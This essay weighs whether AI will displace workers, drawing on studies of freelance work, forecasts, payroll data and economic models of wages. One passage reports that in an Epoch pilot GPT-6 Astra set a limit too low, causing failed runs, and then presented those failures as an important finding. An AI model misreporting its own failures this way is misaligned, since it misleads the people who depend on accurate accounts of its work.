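A client who hires a freelancer has already decided what needs doing, collected the files and written the instructions. An employee often has to work out what the problem is, get information from colleagues, notice when priorities change and answer for the result months later. An AI could therefore complete most freelance projects and still be unable to do an employee's job. This difference protects freelancers less, because they earn their living by completing projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

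For *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models some of Epoch staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented the failures as an important finding.

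Results like these are consistent with little effect on employment now and a larger one later. An employer keeps the employee while the AI's work still needs fixing, but can hand over the whole task once that work is good enough. Epoch dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch has since partly automated that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November retest, including Fable 5.2, met the standard for employees on the remaining tasks.

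Whether an AI system counts as AGI depends on the definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of the tasks.

Employers may not use a machine just because it can do a task, and physical work shows this most clearly. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Technologists who expect AI to displace workers within five years are therefore mostly talking about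 office work, where AI is already cheap, unless they also expect robot prices to fall much faster than before.

### How accurate have technologists' forecasts been?

Early predictions by AI researchers were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field who later won the Nobel prize in economics, forecast in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. In 1970 another founder, Marvin Minsky, predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Both forecasts appear in the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), which can't be used to measure how often such forecasts fail because it leaves out those that came true.

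Simon and Minsky overestimated the technology, but Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed mainly at the last step, where he inferred AI's effect on employment from its abilities. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted the mistake.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September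 2026.

Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, also underestimated it. He predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to expect anything a leader promised in six months to take six to eighteen. Tripling Amodei's upper limit of five years, in line with the top of that range, gives fifteen years, or 2040. However, Todd derived his rule from AI's progress, and employment may lag further behind.

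Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, however, found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, respondents predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

Simple extrapolation has sometimes underestimated AI progress as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls that METR's long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster guessed 24 hours to allow for faster progress. Soon afterwards, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by May leading models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's test.

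This record is a good reason to take capability trends seriously, but it is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The people who were most accurate about AI's abilities have not yet shown that they can also predict what employers will do.

### What has happened to employment so far?

The strongest sign of displacement comes from US payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used data from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. It found that employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. A later version put the decline at 16%. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline.

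That pattern would fit AI replacing beginners first, but it could have other causes. Interest rates rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford team adjusted for shocks that affect a whole firm, which deals with part of this problem, but firms under pressure may still have cut junior technical jobs first for reasons unrelated to AI.

Other studies found almost no effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in any of them, and ruled out average effects above about 2%. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of US occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than during earlier waves of technology,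 and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. Both studies mostly cover a period before AI agents could complete long tasks, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about the systems of late 2026.

More recent figures still show no general rise in unemployment. The US rate was 4.2% in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, Lichtenberg reports. In July, Anthropic's Peter McCrory compared workers whose tasks people often automate with the company's model, Claude, with other workers, and found that unemployment had not risen more in the first group. He attributes this to Claude's uneven abilities, since there is no occupation in the O\*NET database for which Claude handles every task. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

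McCrory's finding and the Stanford result can both be true. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job does not count toward any occupation's unemployment. Firms could stop hiring beginners without visibly raising unemployment among, say, accountants. Payroll records would show the change sooner, and such a change would matter for Amodei's warning, which was partly about entry-level jobs. But a relative decline of 16% in the most exposed occupations is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

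Amodei's account has changed more than once. In May 2026 he said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive, which is close to what the weak-links model predicts for partial automation. A month later he argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

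Critics sometimes dismiss such warnings as marketing, because a product that can replace half of all junior staff sounds valuable. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also profits when AI companies grow, argues that AI will not cause mass unemployment. Commercial interest is a reason to check both claims against the data, but it doesn't show which is right.

It is also too early to judge Amodei's 2025 forecast. He gave a range of one to five years, which ends in May 2030, and unemployment of 4.2% after thirteen months rules out only the fastest version. There is still time for a rise of the size he described, since US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the financial crisis that began in 2007.

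## Is past automation a guide to what general AI would do to jobs?

Many economists answer forecasts of mass unemployment by pointing to the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. The British economist David Schloss named it in 1891, when he described pieceworkers who held back because they thought working fast would take jobs from others. In May 2026 David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, used the argument against warnings about AI in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. He argues that human wants have no fixed limit, so AI taking over a task need not leave less work for people.

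To conclude that AI won't cause lasting unemployment, George needs three premises:

- The amount of work isn't fixed. Cheaper production leaves people with more to spend, and they spend it on other things.
- New kinds of work appear.
- Employers hire people to do the new work.

George argues at length, mostly from history, that demand will grow and new kinds of work will appear, but he largely takes for granted that people will get the jobs.

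### The historical record

The economist Alex Imas writes in *What will be scarce?* that farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent more of their rising incomes on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between industries to people wanting different things as they get richer.

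George also cites John Maynard Keynes, who nearly a hundred years ago expected machines to shorten the working week to 15 hours. Keynes was wrong about the number, but people did take some of the gains from automation as free time. Bharat Chandar, one of the economists behind the Stanford payroll study, notes in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that people in Western countries worked around 40% more in the mid-19th century than they do today.

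The best-known evidence on new kinds of work comes from David Autor of MIT and his colleagues, who found that about six in ten US workers in 2018 held jobs that did not exist in 1940. The figure includes new specialties within old occupations, so it does not mean that most work is entirely unlike that of 1940. A 2023 review of more than 100 studies, which EACCNY (a transatlantic chamber of commerce) cites, found that technology had created more work than it displaced.

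Good overall employment figures can hide bad outcomes for the people whose jobs disappeared. George uses travel agents as a success story. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, and he says the agents who left found other work. His evidence is that the national age-adjusted employment rate has barely changed since then, but that doesn't show what happened to the travel agents. Average weekly pay at travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the overall average, but that could be partly because the lowest-paid agents left.

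Computers are a clearer case of lasting harm. Autor (2024) argues that they eliminated many middle-skill jobs in offices and factories, and that 60% of adults without a bachelor's degree ended up in low-paid service work because they had no better options. Chandar points to studies that found long-lasting losses among workers exposed to industrial robots, the automation of routine work and foreign competition. Some workers can therefore be left permanently worse off even if the economy keeps creating jobs.

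### Would people get the new jobs?

The best argument that AGI would be different is that demand will grow and new work will appear, but employers would not need people to do that work. A laid-off bookkeeper could retrain as a financial analyst because the spreadsheet could not do the analyst's job. An AGI could learn that job too, probably faster than the bookkeeper could.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) explain why new job titles would offer workers little protection from AGI. They divide work into basic mental operations, much smaller than the tasks in occupational databases. Prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI models) is a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, writing a draft, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, and people did all of these things long before the job existed. If new jobs only recombine old abilities,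 a machine with all of those abilities could do a new job as soon as someone thought of it. Autor's six-in-ten figure is therefore good evidence that new work appears, but it can't show whether people or machines would do that work after AGI.

This argument does not commit the lump-of-labor fallacy of assuming a fixed amount of work, and may even rely on the amount not being fixed. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) that if people can always find more useful work, so can AGI. A reader's comment under the post imagines an economy with 100 times as many AI workers as people, where unemployment across the combined workforce could be only about 1% even if every person were out of work.

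Cruder forecasts do rest on the fallacy. Someone who predicts that half of all workers will lose their jobs because AI can do half of all tasks has ignored the growth in demand and the tasks that AI can't do.

Byrnes also argues that economists hold contradictory beliefs about AGI. They have learned from labor markets that extra workers find new things to do, which keeps wages high, and from product markets that manufacturers respond to high prices by making more, which brings prices down. AGI would be a worker that factories can produce, so the two lessons imply opposite things about its price. Companies can profit by building more AGI workers if they are expensive, and by finding more uses for them if they are cheap. Byrnes says the price depends on whether supply or demand grows faster, and that the two together imply growth far above 100% a year, which most economists consider absurd.

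Anyone who applies only one of these lessons does face the contradiction, but it doesn't establish how fast growth would be. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and Byrnes's post contains no estimate of how long. Some economists have also worked on the problem since he wrote it. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong post *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, complains that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, so small changes to existing models are much easier to publish.

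### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Economists can reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, a less able producer still gains by specializing where its disadvantage is smallest. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary because typing would take time away from operating. *What will remain for people to do* applies this reasoning to AGI, arguing that even if machines were more productive at every task, they would not necessarily do every task, because using them for one would mean giving up another.

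This is correct, but it says nothing about how much the work would pay. Suppose that an AI system produces ten units an hour and a person produces one. An employer who can rent the AI for $2 an hour pays $0.20 a unit, and so has no reason to pay a person more than $0.20 an hour. In general,

highest possible wage = price of an AI-hour × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour).

Specializing helps, because people can choose the tasks at which this ratio is highest. If AI were ten times as productive at most tasks but only twice as productive at gardening, people would take up gardening and the ceiling would rise:

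| Price of an AI-hour | Ceiling if AI is 10 times as productive | Ceiling if AI is twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| $2 | $0.20 | $1 |
| $500 | $50 | $250 |

The price of an AI-hour therefore matters at least as much as how capable the AI is. Byrnes guesses that running an AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that computing power stays scarce. He finds that wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. If that computing power had better uses, such as developing fusion energy, it would be expensive, and people would keep many ordinary jobs at good pay. However, a price of $500 an hour would also be a strong incentive to build more chips, so it would last only if demand kept up with supply.

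Korinek and Suh show what could happen to wages as automation approaches 100%. In their model, machines learn to do harder and harder tasks, and displaced workers crowd into the ones that remain. Eventually there are so many workers for so few tasks that some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. This happens once the automated share of tasks exceeds

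K ÷ (K + L),

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. With the values at the start of their simulations (4.6 and 1), the threshold is 82%. Wages can therefore collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do. Investment in more machines raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment.

In the scenario where AI automates everything within twenty years, wages rise a little and then collapse. Cunningham puts the fall at about 85%. Korinek and Suh do not state a percentage, but their published parameters imply a fall of about 64% from the starting wage, and more from the later peak. Everyone stays employed because the model assumes that people work for whatever wage they can get. In reality, at $0.20 an hour, or any wage below the legal minimum, most people would lose their jobs or stop looking for work, so the participation rate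 would collapse too.

A low wage would matter less if prices fell as much. In the example with the $2 AI-hour, competition would push the price of a unit down to about $0.20, so an hour's wage would still buy what the worker could make alone. But people today earn far more than they could produce alone, because they work with land, buildings and machines. If the owners could earn more by using these with AI, workers would lose that advantage.

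This helps explain why Restrepo is more optimistic than Korinek and Suh. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that average wages would be higher after AGI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources, although labor's relative role would shrink. Korinek and Suh also consider what happens if a resource such as minerals is in fixed supply and accounts for a tenth of output. Wages then peak after about ten years and fall to what a machine earns within 25 years, even though some tasks always remain for people. But they also find that automated research could make wages rise again after a collapse, because better technology raises what both people and machines produce.

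### Demand for human service

The wage ceiling applies only when customers don't care who does the work, and Imas thinks they often will care. As AI makes goods cheap, he expects people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where customers are paying partly for the human. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople. Starbucks tried to run its cafes with more automation and fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

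Some of his evidence comes from current household spending. The richest fifth of US households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. This doesn't show that rich households are paying for human contact itself, since no machine has yet offered an equally good education or evening out. An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel tests the preference more directly. People bid on art prints, and they valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, compared with 21% more for an AI-generated one. This result about art may not carry over to nursing or teaching.

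Even a small preference for service by people could support high wages in a much larger economy. If output rose tenfold and people spent a tenth of it on human service, pay for that service would equal all of today's output, which is well above today's total wages. Imas concedes that labor's share of income may still fall.

Customers would still need money to pay for human service. A comment under Byrnes's post objects that if people could sell only to other people while buying AI-made goods, they would gradually lose their wealth unless they also owned capital or received state support. Human service could then provide work and status, but much of the money spent on it would come from owning AI. Imas also warns that poorer countries whose economies depend on exporting goods may be unable to make the same transition.

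The preference may not last, either. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as the work of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. But they note that it may be hard to keep human judges if AI judges prove much fairer.

### Choosing a reference class

In 2017 a group of leading researchers wrote that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction, a remark quoted in *What will remain for people to do*. Even people who agree have to decide which history to use:

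| Reference class | What it predicts for AGI | The similarity it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier machines and human workers | Painful adjustment, then new jobs and higher wages | People can still do valuable work that machines can't |
| Engines and horses | Demand for human labor collapses while the economy grows | The machine does everything the worker was paid for, at lower cost |
| Machines and human muscle | Thinking loses most of its market value, and people live by other abilities | The machine replaces one kind of ability and leaves others |
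| The shift from agrarian to industrial growth | Growth becomes many times faster | A new way of producing removes an old limit on growth |

Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their work wasn't worth enough to cover their feed and stabling. The usual objection to comparing workers with horses is that people can learn new jobs. That is a good objection for earlier machines, but a weak one for AGI, which could learn the new jobs too. Freethink raises practical objections, including the cost of checking an AI's work, but these would matter less if an AI could check work as well as a person. Unlike horses, people would still own property and vote, so they could receive income from AI even if employers no longer wanted their labor.

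The comparison with muscle is more encouraging, because people kept working after engines replaced most human strength, relying more on thought, dexterity and contact with others. If AI replaced only thinking, physical and personal work would remain. If AGI were combined with capable robots, jobs would depend mainly on the demand for human service that Imas describes.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, compares the effect of general AI to the shift from agrarian to industrial growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, he specifies that he means AI that can do most or all human tasks, including running companies and designing experiments. The comparison is useful for challenging the assumption that growth must stay at about 2% a year, but it is a much weaker guide to what would happen to jobs. Industrial growth eventually raised wages because factories needed workers,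 and an economy run by AGI might not need them.

Whether past automation is a guide to general AI's effect on jobs depends mainly on whether AI automates work partially or completely. History is a guide to partial automation because every past case was partial, and it shows that the effect on workers varies with the tasks that machines take over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) distinguishes between expert and inexpert tasks. As Imas summarizes the argument, accounting software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, so the remaining jobs were fewer, more specialized and better paid. Inventory systems took over the harder parts of warehouse work, so employment grew and wages fell.

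Complete automation of human labor has no precedent. Economists can't infer its effects from past wage growth, because in Korinek and Suh's scenarios wages rise early in gradual automation whether or not they later collapse. Horses show that demand for one kind of worker can disappear, but they are a single case and, unlike people, could not own the machines that replaced them. Economists who expect AI to leave important tasks to people are right to rely on the historical record, but applying that record to AGI assumes that such tasks will remain, which is the point in dispute.

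### Speed of adjustment

AI could also differ from earlier technologies by automating work faster, even if it never automated everything. The share of American workers in farming fell by about a third of a percentage point a year over more than a century. At that pace, much of the decline can happen as older farmers retire and their children choose other work. An office worker who loses a job to AI in mid-career has to find a new occupation within months.

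Korinek and Jones, with three colleagues, separate the effects of rapid automation from those of full automation in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). Their model runs to 2030 and covers only cognitive work, so construction workers and electricians keep their jobs. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Economic growth reaches 15% a year, but nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed because moving to another occupation takes time. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and other wages are 34% higher. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

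The model can't test whether people would get the new jobs, because it assumes the number of new human tasks for each automated one. It does show that very high unemployment among office workers is possible without AGI or a permanent shortage of work. In the model, wages typically end up higher once everyone has adjusted.

Korinek and Suh simulate a sudden burst of automation that leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages collapse within the first few years and don't begin to recover until around the ninth year, once the economy has built enough machines to make labor scarce again.
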